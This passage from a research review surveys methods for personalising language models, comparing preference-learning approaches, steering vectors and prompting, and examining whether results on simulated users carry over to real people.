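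| Informativeness | Concise | Complete, with all the background |
| Style | Friendly and funny | Unfriendly |

Each user has one preference from each row, which makes eight possible users, each with an exact opposite. Suppose Anna wants simple, concise and friendly answers, and Ben wants expert, complete and unfriendly ones. Whenever Anna prefers one answer, Ben prefers the other, so a reward model shared by both is right for one and wrong for the other. The model's average accuracy across the two is always 50%, and the same holds for the other three pairs of opposites.

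If Anna and Ben vote equally often, the best-fitting gap between any two answers is zero, as it would be if neither user had a preference. The two cases differ only in the accuracy of models fitted separately to each user.

Jang and colleagues collected comparisons for each of the six poles. A language model wrote two answers to each of 10,000 instructions, both aimed at the pole, and GPT-4 chose the one that fit the pole better. The researchers also trained the reward model on comparisons that ranked an answer aimed at the pole above a neutral one, and a neutral one above an answer aimed at the opposite pole, so the differences between paired answers varied in size.

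They then trained one chatbot for each pole and served each user by averaging the weights of the three that matched the user's preferences. This method, P-SOUPS, needs six training runs to cover eight combinations of preferences. With ten attributes, it would need 20 runs to cover 1,024 combinations. They mainly compared it with a single chatbot trained on all eight combinations.

GPT-4 compared the methods' answers to 50 questions for each of the eight users, judging one attribute at a time. P-SOUPS won an average of 55.2% of the comparisons that weren't ties across all opponents, the jointly trained chatbot 52.5%, and a plain instruction 51.7%. Ordinary reinforcement learning from general preferences came last with 43.6%, although it came first when GPT-4 judged only which answer was better in general. Human judges ranked the jointly trained chatbot above P-SOUPS.

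All of these methods except ordinary reinforcement learning received the user's three preferences in advance. The experiment therefore tests whether a chatbot can follow known preferences when it writes, not whether it can discover them.

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used the P-SOUPS comparisons to test preference prediction. Its version has 53,000 comparisons and lists six users, perhaps one for each pole, although the text describes eight combinations. The users disagreed about every pair of answers, and the majority verdict matched each user's own choices only 51% to 59% of the time. Even a reward model that reproduced the majority perfectly would therefore predict any one user's choices little better than chance.

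Separate reward models for each user avoided the conflict and did well. The most accurate method across three datasets was a shared model that also learned a set of numbers representing each user, which let it use what people had in common. Putting the user's ID in front of the question was much less effective, and on P-SOUPS it didn't improve with more training data. Results from the separate models showed that the data did contain preferences to learn. Without those results, a researcher might have concluded that the users had no consistent tastes.

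The disagreement in the synthetic data is extreme by design. In a set of real human votes on summaries of Reddit posts, the five most active annotators disagreed on 49% of the pairs, but the majority vote matched each annotator's choice 81% to 87% of the time. Personal models therefore had little room to improve on a shared one, and most methods performed about equally well.

Training a reward model on one person's preferences can also weaken its other abilities. Dong and colleagues took a reward model that already judged safety and reasoning well and trained it further on individual users' choices. On P-SOUPS, it became better at predicting those choices but clearly worse at recognising safe answers and sound reasoning. On the Reddit votes, both abilities stayed about the same. The largest loss across the experiments was 20%. A test that measured only how well the model predicted each user's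 choices would have missed these losses.

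## Testing steering methods

Preference learning methods have to infer what the user wants, whereas in a test of steering the researcher usually chooses the target, such as concise answers. The steering test measures how far the model's answers move towards that target and what else changes.

Most recent tests compare steering vectors with instructions in the prompt. Vectors depend heavily on contrast datasets because a program computes them only from the two contrasting sets of examples.

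### From a contrast dataset to a vector

To compute a vector for conciseness, a program runs the concise answers through the model, records the activations at one layer for every token, and averages them. It does the same with the detailed answers and subtracts one average from the other:

v = (mean activation over concise answers) − (mean activation over detailed answers)

While the model writes a new answer, the program adds this vector, multiplied by a strength α, to each activation h at the chosen layer:

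h′ = h + αv

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the averages are (3, 1) for the concise answers and (1, 2) for the detailed ones. The vector is the difference, (2, −1). With an α of 0.5, an activation of (2, 2) becomes (3, 1.5). With an α of −0.5, it becomes (1, 2.5), which pushes the model towards detail.

The subtraction removes what the two poles share, such as English grammar and the subject of rice, but keeps all average differences between them, including unintended ones such as extra safety warnings in the detailed answers.

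A steering vector has no visible effect if it is too weak and ruins the text if it is too strong, so researchers have to tune the strength α and the layer. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) tried two layers with strengths from 1 to 5. A language model scored the answers to five questions for the target trait and for coherence, both out of 100. Among the settings with an average coherence of at least 75, they kept the one with the highest trait score, then tested nearby strengths in steps of 0.1.

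The best steering strength differs between models. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) tested a vector that makes a model use analogies. On Gemma-2 models, the combined score for analogies, relevance and fluency peaked at a strength of 1.0 and collapsed at higher strengths. On Qwen-2.5 models, the score was still rising at 2.0, the highest strength tested.

### Vectors trained on preference pairs

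The mean difference describes existing answers, but calculating it doesn't test whether adding the vector makes the model write more answers like them. Researchers can instead train the vector, keeping the model's weights fixed, until the steered model favours the target answers.

An early method of this kind, BiPO, uses the DPO loss but trains a vector instead of the model's weights. The loss falls when the vector makes the target answer more likely, and the ordinary answer less likely, than in the unsteered model. During training, BiPO also reverses the vector at random, swapping the two answers when it does, so that the vector can steer in both directions.

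Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, suspect that the comparison with the unsteered model holds BiPO back. A model would almost never mention the Golden Gate Bridge in reply to a programming question, so a vector that keeps it close to its usual behaviour can't make it do so. Their own method, RePS, drops the comparison. For each pair, it calculates a gap from the probabilities that the steered model gives to the two answers:

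gap = β × (log-probability per token of the target answer) − (log-probability per token of the ordinary answer)

The penalty is −log σ(gap), as for a reward model. The number β is at least 1, and it grows when the unsteered model gives the target answer a much lower probability than the ordinary one.

Suppose the target is a funny answer about rice. Early in training, the funny answer has a log-probability of −2 per token and the serious one −1. If β is 1, the gap is −1 and the penalty is 1.31. After training reverses the two log-probabilities, the gap is 1 and the penalty is 0.31. If the funny answer is so unlikely under the unsteered model that β is 3, the penalty starts at 5.0 and is still 1.31 after the same improvement, which leaves more for further training to reduce.

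RePS also trains the vector to suppress the target. It removes any part of the activation that points along the vector, and adds a penalty unless the ordinary answer is then clearly the more likely of the two.

Wu and colleagues tested RePS on concepts from AxBench, such as "terms related to apple trees", with 72 training pairs for each concept. The scores combine concept, relevance and fluency, and the maximum is 2. The researchers steered each Gemma-2 model at two layers, and the table gives the scores from the layer where RePS did better.

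| Model | Instruction | RePS vector | Vector trained to reproduce target answers | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.698 | 0.756 | 0.663 | 0.297 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.075 | 0.892 | 0.788 | 0.322 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1.486 | 1.230 | 1.219 | – |
| Gemma-3-27B | 1.547 | 1.269 | 1.228 | – |

Training mattered a lot on the Gemma-2 models, where the mean difference scored less than half as high as RePS and BiPO never scored above 0.22. RePS beat the instruction only on the smallest model, and only at one of the two layers. On the three larger models, it reached 82% or 83% of the instruction's score, so there is no sign that the gap closes as models grow.

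More elaborate training doesn't always bring a worthwhile improvement. *YaPO* (Bounhar, Elbadry and colleagues, 2026) trained vectors on a sparse version of the activations, a much longer list of mostly zero numbers, each meant to represent one feature. YaPO's training penalty fell below 0.1 within 150 steps, while BiPO's was still above 0.3 after 600. But on questions about customs in three Portuguese-speaking countries, Gemma-2-2B scored 41.7% with YaPO's vectors, 28.9% with BiPO's and 41.0% with the simple mean difference.

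A method's rank can also depend on how carefully researchers set it up. Steering with sparse features did badly when AxBench first appeared. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labelled data to select and name the features, and the same kind of steering performed nearly as well as LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that adds a small set of weights to the model.

### Intent, manner and exact wording

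AxBench's targets are mostly narrow. SteerEval, the benchmark of Xu and colleagues, instead states each target at three levels:

| Level | What the target fixes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | What to express | Be highly enthusiastic |
| Manner | How to express it | Use celebratory emphasis |
| Exact wording | A string that must appear | Include "hooray" |

Each level has 24 targets, divided equally between language, sentiment and personality features. The next table gives combined scores out of 4 for Gemma-2-9B. The level scores are averages of the paper's detailed results, and the paper's text gives slightly lower scores for the vectors.

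| Method | Intent | Manner | Exact wording | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 | 0.81 |
| Plain instruction | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 | 3.10 |
| RePS vector | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 | 2.56 |
| Mean difference | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 | 1.98 |

All three methods steered broad intent about equally well, and training the vector had no real advantage over subtracting two averages. The mean difference did slightly worse on manner, and on exact wording it scored about the same as no steering. RePS kept some control over exact wording on Gemma-2-9B, but scored only about 1.0 on Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Stronger steering often damaged the rest of the answer without producing the required string.

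A likely reason is that these vectors push every token in the same direction. That works for enthusiasm, which can be spread across a whole answer, but "hooray" requires a strong push in one place and none elsewhere. This explanation fits Heyman and Vandeputte's observation that a prompt affects some words much more than others.

The exact-wording level also gives instructions an unusual advantage, because an instruction to include "hooray" already contains the word and the model only has to copy it. Xu and colleagues think narrow targets help explain why prompting does so well on AxBench.

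Adding example pairs to the prompt helped only up to a point. A few pairs brought most of the improvement in intent and manner. Extra pairs usually helped less with exact wording and sometimes lowered the score, perhaps because the model copied other details from them.

### Which traits steer, and where

Even among ordinary writing styles, steering vectors work much better for some than for others. Subbiah and colleagues computed mean-difference vectors for 36 traits from PLUME, the writing benchmark with hidden preferences. For each trait, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote instructions to show or avoid it, and general questions such as what makes a good cup of coffee. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B answered the questions with each instruction, and a judge removed answers that didn't follow the instructions.

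| Among the ten best traits on both models | Among the ten worst on both models |
|---|---|
| Bullet points | Tweet style |
| Step-by-step structure | Third-person perspective |
| Formal tone | Questions and answers |
| Informal tone | Rhyme |
| Rhetorical questions | Conditional expressions |
| Capitals for emphasis | Screenplay |

Subbiah and colleagues suggest that vectors work best for common styles that affect the whole text. Rhyme matters mainly at the ends of lines, so applying the same vector throughout is a clumsy way to produce it. This explanation is less convincing for capitals and rhetorical questions, which also appear only in places. Results for some traits depended on the model. Steering toward emojis worked well on Qwen but not on Llama, and the reverse was true for onomatopoeia.

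Those results come from short questions like those the researchers used to compute and tune the vectors. When they then tested the vectors on summaries and emails based on a source text, many traits became weaker, especially in summaries. Headings and second-person narration transferred poorly, while tweet style became much stronger, perhaps because a summary is already close to a tweet.

The measured losses may come partly from changes in the judge and rating scale, not only from the new tasks. GPT-4.1-mini rated the short answers from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o rated the summaries and emails from −2 to 2. A cleaner test would use one judge throughout.

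PLUME's users want several things at once, such as similes in a children's-book style, so Subbiah and colleagues tested pairs of traits on the original short questions, using different methods to combine the vectors. The table gives results for two of these methods on each model, with both scores out of 100.

| Model and method | Average trait score | Change from one vector alone | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
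| Qwen, each vector at its own layer | 49.9 | −26.6 | 40.5 |
| Qwen, equal-length vectors averaged at layer 20 | 56.4 | −20.1 | 75.9 |
| Llama, each vector at its own layer | 53.0 | −18.9 | 47.7 |
| Llama, equal-length vectors averaged at layer 20 | 49.2 | −22.7 | 87.6 |

Every method lost at least 15 points of trait expression. With four vectors on the writing tasks, most methods scored zero or below on the scale from −2 to 2. Some of this loss is arithmetic, because averaging four vectors of equal length at right angles without changing α leaves each with a quarter of the strength it would have alone. Raising α would compensate, but it would also risk incoherent text and require more tuning.

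The study shows where vectors fail on these tasks, but it didn't test whether a prompt asking for the same four traits would do better.

### Counting the side effects

Yang and colleagues' tests of side effects are part of SteerScope, an evaluation suite they applied to 23 methods on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Nineteen of the methods change activations. The other four are LoRA, full further training, and two kinds of instruction.

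The average side effect is the mean loss across eleven measures, with each loss expressed as a share of its measure's range. If steering lowers accuracy in mathematics from 40% to 30% and the relevance rating from 1.8 to 1.4 out of 2, the losses are 0.10 and 0.20. If the other nine measures don't change, the average side effect is 0.30 / 11, or about 0.03.

Every activation method that expressed the target more strongly than the better kind of instruction also had greater side effects. The strongest alternative to instructions was Heyman and Vandeputte's method, which imitates the uneven effect of a prompt. On Gemma-2-9B, it raised the rating for the target concept by 1.30 points out of 2, but the eleven measures worsened by an average of 12% of their range. AxBench, where the method did well, mostly didn't measure these side effects.

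The next table shows part of the trade-off for Gemma-2-2B, averaged over 50 concepts. All the ratings have a maximum of 2.

| Method | Gain in target concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction written by a language model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Fixed instruction with the concept inserted | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Heyman and Vandeputte's method, all layers | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
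| RePS vector | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| Mean difference | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

The two kinds of instruction differed a good deal, and a comparison that used only the fixed one would have made the activation methods look better. Heyman and Vandeputte's method still produces more of the concept than either instruction, but whether that is worth the loss of relevance depends on the user. Users can't decide this from the composite score, because it gives a loss of mathematical accuracy the same weight as an equal loss of fluency.

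Weak steering sometimes had beneficial side effects, improving results on tests unrelated to the target. When Yang and colleagues reversed the steering direction, those gains disappeared or became losses. The vectors apparently encoded another useful property along with the intended one, much as a conciseness vector might also encode an absence of warnings.

Testing only in English also underestimated how much steering reduces relevance. When the questions were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish, the RePS vector added almost as much of the concept as it did in English, but its loss of relevance rose from 0.48 to 0.82. The loss from the better instruction rose from 0.11 to 0.20.

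### Another user's vector

A steering vector may make answers better for everybody, so an improvement after steering doesn't prove that the vector contains the user's preference. *UPSHIFT* (Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues, 2026) used two controls to check for this.

Their method needs neither written pairs nor a description of the preference. Suppose a user asks about rice, gets a long answer and replies, "Make it shorter." The program subtracts the model's average activation over the original answer from its average over the revised one, then averages these differences over many conversations. The parts specific to each subject, such as rice or tax returns, should mostly cancel, leaving the part that reflects the user's repeated request for shorter answers.

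Wang and colleagues tested this with 40 simulated users. For each one, they gave a language model a real person's public LinkedIn profile and had it hold 60 conversations as that person. The profiles listed careers and qualifications but no stated preferences about answers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which also saw the profile, then compared steered and unsteered answers on ten new topics.

The researchers converted its choices into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. The best setting raised the average rating from 1,364 to 1,605 for Qwen3-8B and from 1,342 to 1,592 for Qwen3-32B. A 241-point gap means an expected win rate of about 80%.

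In one control, the researchers compared answers steered with the vector against answers steered with its opposite for all 40 users. At the best setting, answers steered in the correct direction scored about 240 points higher on the smaller model and 282 on the larger. This shows that the direction matters, but a vector that made answers better for everyone would pass the same test.

In the more informative control, Wang and colleagues took five users and compared each user's own vector with vectors from five other people. The user's own vector was ahead by 32 to 72 points on the smaller model and 37 to 105 on the larger, depending on the settings. Those gaps correspond to win rates between 55% and 65%.

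The advantage over another user's vector is therefore much smaller than the advantage over no steering, so much of the improvement probably came from changes that most of these users liked. Subtracting one figure from the other wouldn't give the exact share due to personalization, because they come from different comparisons. That share is also uncertain because there were only five target users.

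A contrast dataset would make this control much more informative. If Anna always prefers concise answers and Ben always prefers detailed ones, Ben's vector should make Anna's answers worse than no steering. If it makes them better, the vectors contain something other than the planted preferences. Wang and colleagues couldn't make this prediction because they gave their users careers instead of preferences.

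### A dial for strength

The best argument for steering vectors is that their strength is adjustable. A prompt such as "Be slightly more formal" doesn't specify how much "slightly" is, whereas a vector's strength, α, can be raised from 0.10 to 0.15. In Diallo and colleagues' study of emotional tone, a strength of about 0.15 clearly increased most target emotions, and readers could still understand the text easily.

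Bo and colleagues let chatbot users control the strength of steering vectors for preferences such as budget or luxury. In tests on five small models, the preference expressed in the output changed almost in proportion to the steering strength, within the range each model could tolerate.

Fourteen people then planned gifts, holidays, restaurant visits and meals with four versions of a chatbot based on Gemma-2-9B. One version had only a text box. Another added a slider for steering strength, the third had people compare answers beforehand to set the strength, and the last adjusted it according to their replies. Before starting, participants rated their own preferences from 1 to 10.

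The correlation between these ratings and the preference in the chatbot's answers was 0.44 across the three steered versions and 0.11 with the text box alone. People were still about equally satisfied with all four versions and felt about equally in control.

The figure of 0.44 probably overstates the vectors' effect. The version that compared answers beforehand had the highest correlation with people's preferences, at 0.59, but the steering strength it set had almost no relation to what the chatbot wrote. It settled firmly on budget options for one participant, who had to ask repeatedly for designer goods. Some of the match therefore came from corrections that people typed into the text box.

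The same study shows that a vector and an instruction can work together. Someone on a low income may ask for a treat without wanting the most expensive restaurant. A vector towards budget options can set the usual price range, and the request can move the answer towards its upper end.

A vector is also harder for a user to override than an instruction. Wu and colleagues had models keep certain concepts out of their answers while the user told them to ignore that rule. On Gemma-3-27B, an instruction placed before the question scored 0.275 out of 2, and a RePS vector scored 0.734. When nobody tried to override the rule, instructions kept the concepts out better than vectors did. Resistance to overrides is useful to a company that wants to enforce a rule, but less useful to a user who wants a detailed answer just once.

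### Preferences without a name

Another argument for vectors, from Diallo and colleagues, is that a program can compute one from two sets of texts even if nobody can describe how the sets differ. Someone who wants a storm to feel more uncomfortable, but can't say what would make it so, could collect passages that have the right effect and passages that don't.

The main benchmarks don't test this. SteerEval's targets have names, and SteerScope had a language model turn each concept's name into an instruction. That instruction contains the information that the person with the storm can't provide. These results are good evidence that people who can name a style should usually just ask for it, but weak evidence about people who can't.

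It doesn't follow that vectors would win if the name were missing, because prompts can also work from examples. Cho, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Tuning-Free Personalized Alignment via Trial-Error-Explain In-Context Learning*, extended the idea that Gao and Das had tested on cooking questions. Their method builds a prompt for each author:

1. The prompt starts with a few texts by the author.
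2. The model attempts a task for which the author's own text is available.
3. It compares the two texts and explains how its attempt differs in style.
4. Unless the attempt was already close enough, the program adds it to the prompt as a bad example, together with the explanation.
5. The program repeats this for all seven training texts, four times over, and keeps the version of the prompt that works best on two further texts.

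Cho and colleagues tested this on 20 students and journalists. GPT-4o saw five texts by an author and chose which of two new texts was closer in style, one by the model and one by the author. A win rate of 50% would mean that GPT-4o could no longer tell them apart. These are the results for the students' emails and essays:

| Prompt | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Author's texts only | 21.0% | 43.5% |
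| With failed attempts, but no explanations | 23.5% | 46.0% |
| With failed attempts and explanations | 31.0% | 54.5% |

Failed attempts alone added only 2.5 points. Most of the improvement came from explanations, much as in the tests by Gao and Das. Smaller models gained little from the method because they kept writing in the style of the bad examples.

The test was probably easier than ordinary use, because Cho and colleagues chose the authors whose style the judge recognised most reliably, which favours people who write consistently. Since these were real authors, nobody could check whether the explanations named the right features.

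A contrast dataset could provide a fairer comparison. The builder would plant a preference for conciseness and give every method the same pairs without mentioning conciseness or length. One method would compute a vector from the pairs, and another would put some of them in a prompt. The builder, who knows the preference, could still measure conciseness by counting the words in the new answers. UPSHIFT is similar to the vector method, since it works from revisions without a description of the user, but Wang and colleagues didn't compare it with a prompt that contained the same conversations.

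It is also unclear how far these rankings apply to the strongest models. Most of the vector results come from models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and the largest model in these tests had 32 billion. Computing and adding a vector requires access to a model's activations, so researchers can't do it with models that companies offer only through a text interface. Subbiah and colleagues say they can't tell whether the limits they found apply to much larger models.

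Instructions may be harder to beat on larger models, which tend to follow them better. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, the instruction's score rose from about 0.7 on the 2-billion-parameter model to 1.55 on the 27-billion-parameter one, although the concepts and the maximum answer length also changed. However, the larger models were also more easily persuaded to abandon a rule in their prompt.

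## Whether results carry over to real people

Most of the users in the tests so far were simulated with rules or prompted models. When researchers repeat these tests with real people, people usually still prefer the methods' answers to a standard model's. There is much less evidence that the methods learn how one person's taste differs from another's.

### A shared taste and no measurable personal ones

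The strongest evidence against transfer comes from Eldagla and colleagues. Their method, Reward Basis Decomposition, scores an answer for each user as follows:

score = e · (shared direction + personal direction)

Here e is the answer's embedding, and the dot means multiplying the matching numbers in two lists and adding the results. Setting every personal direction to zero leaves one reward model for everyone, and the resulting change in accuracy measures how much the personal part contributes.

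On the 60 planted users, personal directions raised held-out accuracy from 52% to 91%. The directions used to make the labels scored 100%, so the method recovered most of the planted preferences.

Personal directions brought no such gain on PRISM or Community Alignment. On Community Alignment, the fitted model was more accurate than the pretrained one (67% versus 64%), but all of the improvement came from the shared direction. Removing the personal directions changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

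Eldagla and colleagues checked whether their own settings had caused this. Training penalises large personal directions, but the result was the same when they varied or removed the penalty, and when they looked only at the 141 people with at least 200 pairs each.

They also fitted the model to 140 people and then tried to adapt it to 60 new people. The shared direction alone predicted 66.6% of the new people's choices. Adding a personal direction learned from five of each person's pairs lowered accuracy to 65.4%, and with 50 pairs accuracy was still only 66.1%.

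### What the injected preference rules out

The artificial preference that raised accuracy on PRISM from 54% to 83% shows that the method isn't blind to personal preferences in real answers. Eldagla and colleagues added it in three steps:

1. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected answer's embedding from the chosen answer's.
2. They picked a direction and removed the part of this difference that lay along it.
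3. They divided the users into two groups and added a fixed amount along the direction for one group and against it for the other.

A random direction and directions for confidence and fluency all gave nearly the same result, with only 15 pairs per user.

The method might miss a preference weaker than the weakest one tested, which was half the size of a typical difference between two answers. The injected preferences were also simpler than people's tastes are likely to be. Users were split into two groups with exactly opposite tastes, and everyone in a group had the same taste. The method could therefore learn the preference direction from all the users together, and needed each person's 15 pairs only to decide which group they belonged to. If everyone had a different taste, the method could learn much less from combining their data.

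A preference may also take a form that the method can't represent. Someone may want short recipes but long explanations of medical results. A single personal direction that favours conciseness everywhere would make that person's medical explanations too short.

### Synthetic training that people liked

In *FSPO*, Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025) trained a model on synthetic preferences and then tested it on real people. Each training prompt contained a few choices by one simulated user, followed by a new question. Training raised the probability of the answer that user preferred. Because the user varied between prompts, the model had to infer each user's taste from the choices in the prompt.

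The model tested on real people had learned from 1,500 invented people of different ages, genders and regions. Singh and colleagues considered two properties of this data crucial for transfer, the first of which was variety. For a question about learning to cook, a language model first listed different approaches, such as watching videos, using a recipe book or taking a class, and then wrote an answer for each. Answers to the same question had an average similarity of 0.71 when several models wrote them, compared with 0.94 when one small model answered repeatedly.

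The second property was consistency. If a description says nothing about food, the simulated user may prefer vegan cakes in one pair and a steakhouse in the next. GPT-4o resolved such cases by making one choice at random and adding it to the description, so that later choices would agree with it. Before this step, repeated judgements were about as unpredictable as a 66–34 split. Afterwards, they were closer to 97–3, which is probably more consistent than most people.

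On simulated users, the personalised model from Singh and colleagues gave answers that beat the original Llama model's 82.6% of the time, or 90.3% if it first wrote a description of the user. The researchers then recruited 50 people, who judged some pairs of answers and compared new ones. The evaluation had 11 questions. The personalised answers won 68% of comparisons with the original model and 72% with a model trained to imitate varied answers from the dataset.

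The method's advantage was smaller with real people but still clear. How much of it came from personalization is less clear. On the simulated users, ordinary preference training, apparently without any examples of the user's choices, already won 72.4% of comparisons with the original model. It therefore achieved about two thirds of the full method's gain over 50% without information about the user. The human test didn't include this model, or answers based on another participant's choices, so the 68% result may come largely from improvements that most people like.

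The same doubt applies to a method that Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) tested on both simulated and real users. It gives each person a weighted mix of shared scoring functions and estimates the weights using 10 to 20 well-chosen comparisons. Real users preferred its answers to GPT-4o's default ones 67% of the time, but this comparison doesn't test whether another person's weights would have worked as well.

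### People playing a part and people being themselves

In *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*, Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) asked some participants to follow a planted preference and others to follow their own. Their method, UserAlign, starts with a pool of answers to one question and repeatedly shows the user the answer that currently looks best beside one that might still beat it. After each choice, it rules out every set of preferences that would have led to the opposite choice. This works quickly but assumes the user never makes a mistake or changes their mind.

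After tests with simulated users, the researchers recruited 960 people. Some chose between 20 answers to a question about food, and others between 40 images, such as designs for a video game hero. Half read a short description of a person and chose as that person would. At the end, everyone compared the selected answer or image with the model's standard one. The table shows how often the selected one won, after 10 comparisons for food and 20 for images.

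| Task and whose taste | Answer picked at random | Best answer after random comparisons | UserAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food, assigned persona | 44.2% | 78.3% | 89.2% |
| Food, own taste | 43.8% | 76.7% | 85.8% |
| Images, assigned persona | 46.9% | 81.5% | 90.0% |
| Images, own taste | 42.3% | 79.2% | 82.4% |

The method carried over well to human users. It did slightly worse when people followed their own taste, by 3 points for food and 8 for images, but with 120 people in each group, these differences could be due to chance. For images chosen by personal taste, it beat random comparisons by only 3 points, also within the margin of error.

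This was an easier task than predicting choices in PRISM. Each session lasted about seven and a half minutes and covered a single question, and the method only had to pick from a fixed pool of answers. The winning answer had probably won several comparisons earlier in the same session. The experiment shows that people can guide a program to an answer they like, but it doesn't show that the program could use what it learned from one question to answer their next one.

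### PRISM's participants two years later

*PRISM-X* tested personalisation on the people whose preferences had supplied the training data. Two years after PRISM, 530 of its participants from 52 countries returned and talked to four models without knowing which was which:

- a standard Llama model;
- a model whose prompt described the participant;
- a model trained with DPO on everybody's PRISM choices;
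- a model trained on the same choices, with a set of learned numbers for each participant.

Participants preferred both trained models to the standard one and to the one with a description in its prompt. But the model with personal numbers did only slightly better than the one trained on everybody's choices. Reward Basis Decomposition reported similar results, although it tested predictions of old votes instead of asking people to judge new conversations.

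People's tastes may have changed over the two years, which could have hidden some of the benefit. The shared model can also personalise a little without knowing who is asking, because people with different tastes tend to ask different questions.

Training also made the models wordier, more flattering and more inclined to build a relationship with the user. People rewarded these traits in sessions averaging 52 minutes, but might not want them in the long run. A higher rating from real people is therefore not always evidence that a method has learned what they would want on reflection.

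The researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. Overall, the simulated users ranked the four models in roughly the same order as the humans did. But they matched participants' individual judgements far less well than people match their own earlier judgements. They also chose different topics and were more influenced by an answer's position on the screen. Such simulations can help a researcher choose between methods, but they can't show whether a method suits a particular person.

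The problem extends beyond GPT-4o. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compared 24 simulated users with real people on coding and writing tasks and found large differences in behaviour. The simulators missed some things that real users do and added others that real users don't.

Even differences between countries are hard to find in models trained on PRISM. In a small exploratory experiment, researchers trained four copies of a half-billion-parameter language model, each on about 600 choices by people in a different country (the United States, Britain, Chile and Mexico). They used only conversations in which participants could talk about anything, leaving out those meant to be about values or controversies. A classifier using 22 features of style, such as length and punctuation, distinguished the American-trained model's text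 from the British-trained model's only 53% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On survey questions, none of the four models was reliably closer to the opinions of its own country.

This is weak evidence because the model is tiny and there is little data. Still, 600 pairs contrasting British and American spelling would probably have had an obvious effect. PRISM's participants had no such pairs to choose between, so British participants couldn't show a preference for spellings like "colour".

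### When the choice of method matters

Dong and colleagues compared eight methods on constructed and human preferences. The methods' accuracies differed by as much as 36% when users strongly disagreed, but all except one had nearly the same accuracy on human votes about Reddit summaries. The exception, which looked up a user's earlier choices and put them in a language model's prompt, did little better than guessing on any dataset.

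The same method came first on both kinds of data, so a researcher relying on the constructed data would have picked the best method but greatly overestimated its advantage over the others.

Dong and colleagues explain this by the *room for personalisation*, the gap between how consistently a person chooses and how well a shared model predicts those choices. Users in P-SOUPS are perfectly consistent, but the majority verdict matches their choices only 51% to 59% of the time, which leaves room for an improvement of 41 to 49 percentage points.

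Nobody asked the Reddit annotators to judge the same pair twice, so their consistency is unknown. Dong and colleagues think people are unlikely to agree with their own earlier choices more than 90% of the time, a figure they take from research on survey scores. The majority verdict matches the annotators' choices 81% to 87% of the time, so a method that predicts individual choices could improve on it by only 3 to 9 percentage points if that limit holds. This estimate may be slightly too low, because each annotator's own vote counts towards the majority.

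### What human choices cost

*Human or Synthetic?* estimates that a human-labelled preference pair costs $1.30, while a synthetic pair costs about one cent for helpfulness or two cents for summaries. At these prices, $1,000 buys 769 human-labelled pairs or about 98,000 synthetic helpfulness pairs.

The study trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on either human or synthetic data, and a language model judged their answers. On helpfulness, most of the improvement from synthetic data came within the first few hundred dollars of spending. Human data overtook it for two of the three models, but only at $13,000. On summaries, human data never caught up. Splitting $13,000 between the two generally did worse than spending it all on the better one.

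Human data also varied considerably in quality. One dataset inferred preferences from Reddit comment scores, much like the votes that Gao and Das used, and training on it made all three models less helpful. Reddit scores also reflect jokes, visibility and the habits of the forum.

These results support using synthetic data to teach a model what makes a generally good answer. They don't show that synthetic data can replace information about individuals, because the judge measured general quality. A language model judge may also favour answers shaped by another language model's labels. For personal tastes, the prices mainly show why real datasets are small. At $1.30 per pair, collecting the 225 pairs that a typical Community Alignment user supplied would cost about $290 per person.

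### Why real preferences are harder to learn

Weak preferences take many choices to detect. Suppose half of all users lean towards concise answers and half towards detailed ones, so a shared model predicts 50% of their choices correctly. A personal method predicts that each user will always choose the kind they chose more often in the past. The table shows this method's expected accuracy on new pairs after 15 past choices, as in the PRISM injection test, and after 225.

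| How often users choose the kind they prefer | After 15 choices | After 225 choices |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 100% | 100% |
| 60% of the time | 56% | 60% |
| 55% of the time | 52% | 54% |

If a user chooses the style they prefer only 60% of the time, the method gets their preference backwards 21% of the time after 15 choices. Even when it gets the preference right, it can't predict more than 60% of their choices. Neither problem occurs with a simulated user who always chooses the concise answer.

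Eldagla and colleagues found no benefit even for people with more than 200 pairs, so a lack of pairs can't be the whole explanation. But a real person's pairs seldom all concern the same quality. If only one pair in ten sets a concise answer against a detailed one, 225 pairs contain about 22 choices that are useful for learning that preference. The others differ in accuracy, tone or subject.

Real choices are also less stable than planted ones, as the experiments on choice blindness suggest. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about someone, ten participants judged the same pairs of answers again after three days. When they had first called an answer only "slightly better", they often didn't choose it consistently, so the researchers tested their models only on pairs where one answer had been "much better". This resembles the margin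 Eldagla and colleagues used for their planted users.

A test on human data can also fail to predict what other people will want in a different setting. The shared direction that Eldagla and colleagues fitted to PRISM ordered only 60% of Community Alignment's pairs correctly, compared with 64% for the pretrained reward model and 71% for a direction fitted to Community Alignment itself. Both datasets record real people's choices, but their participants compared different kinds of answers.

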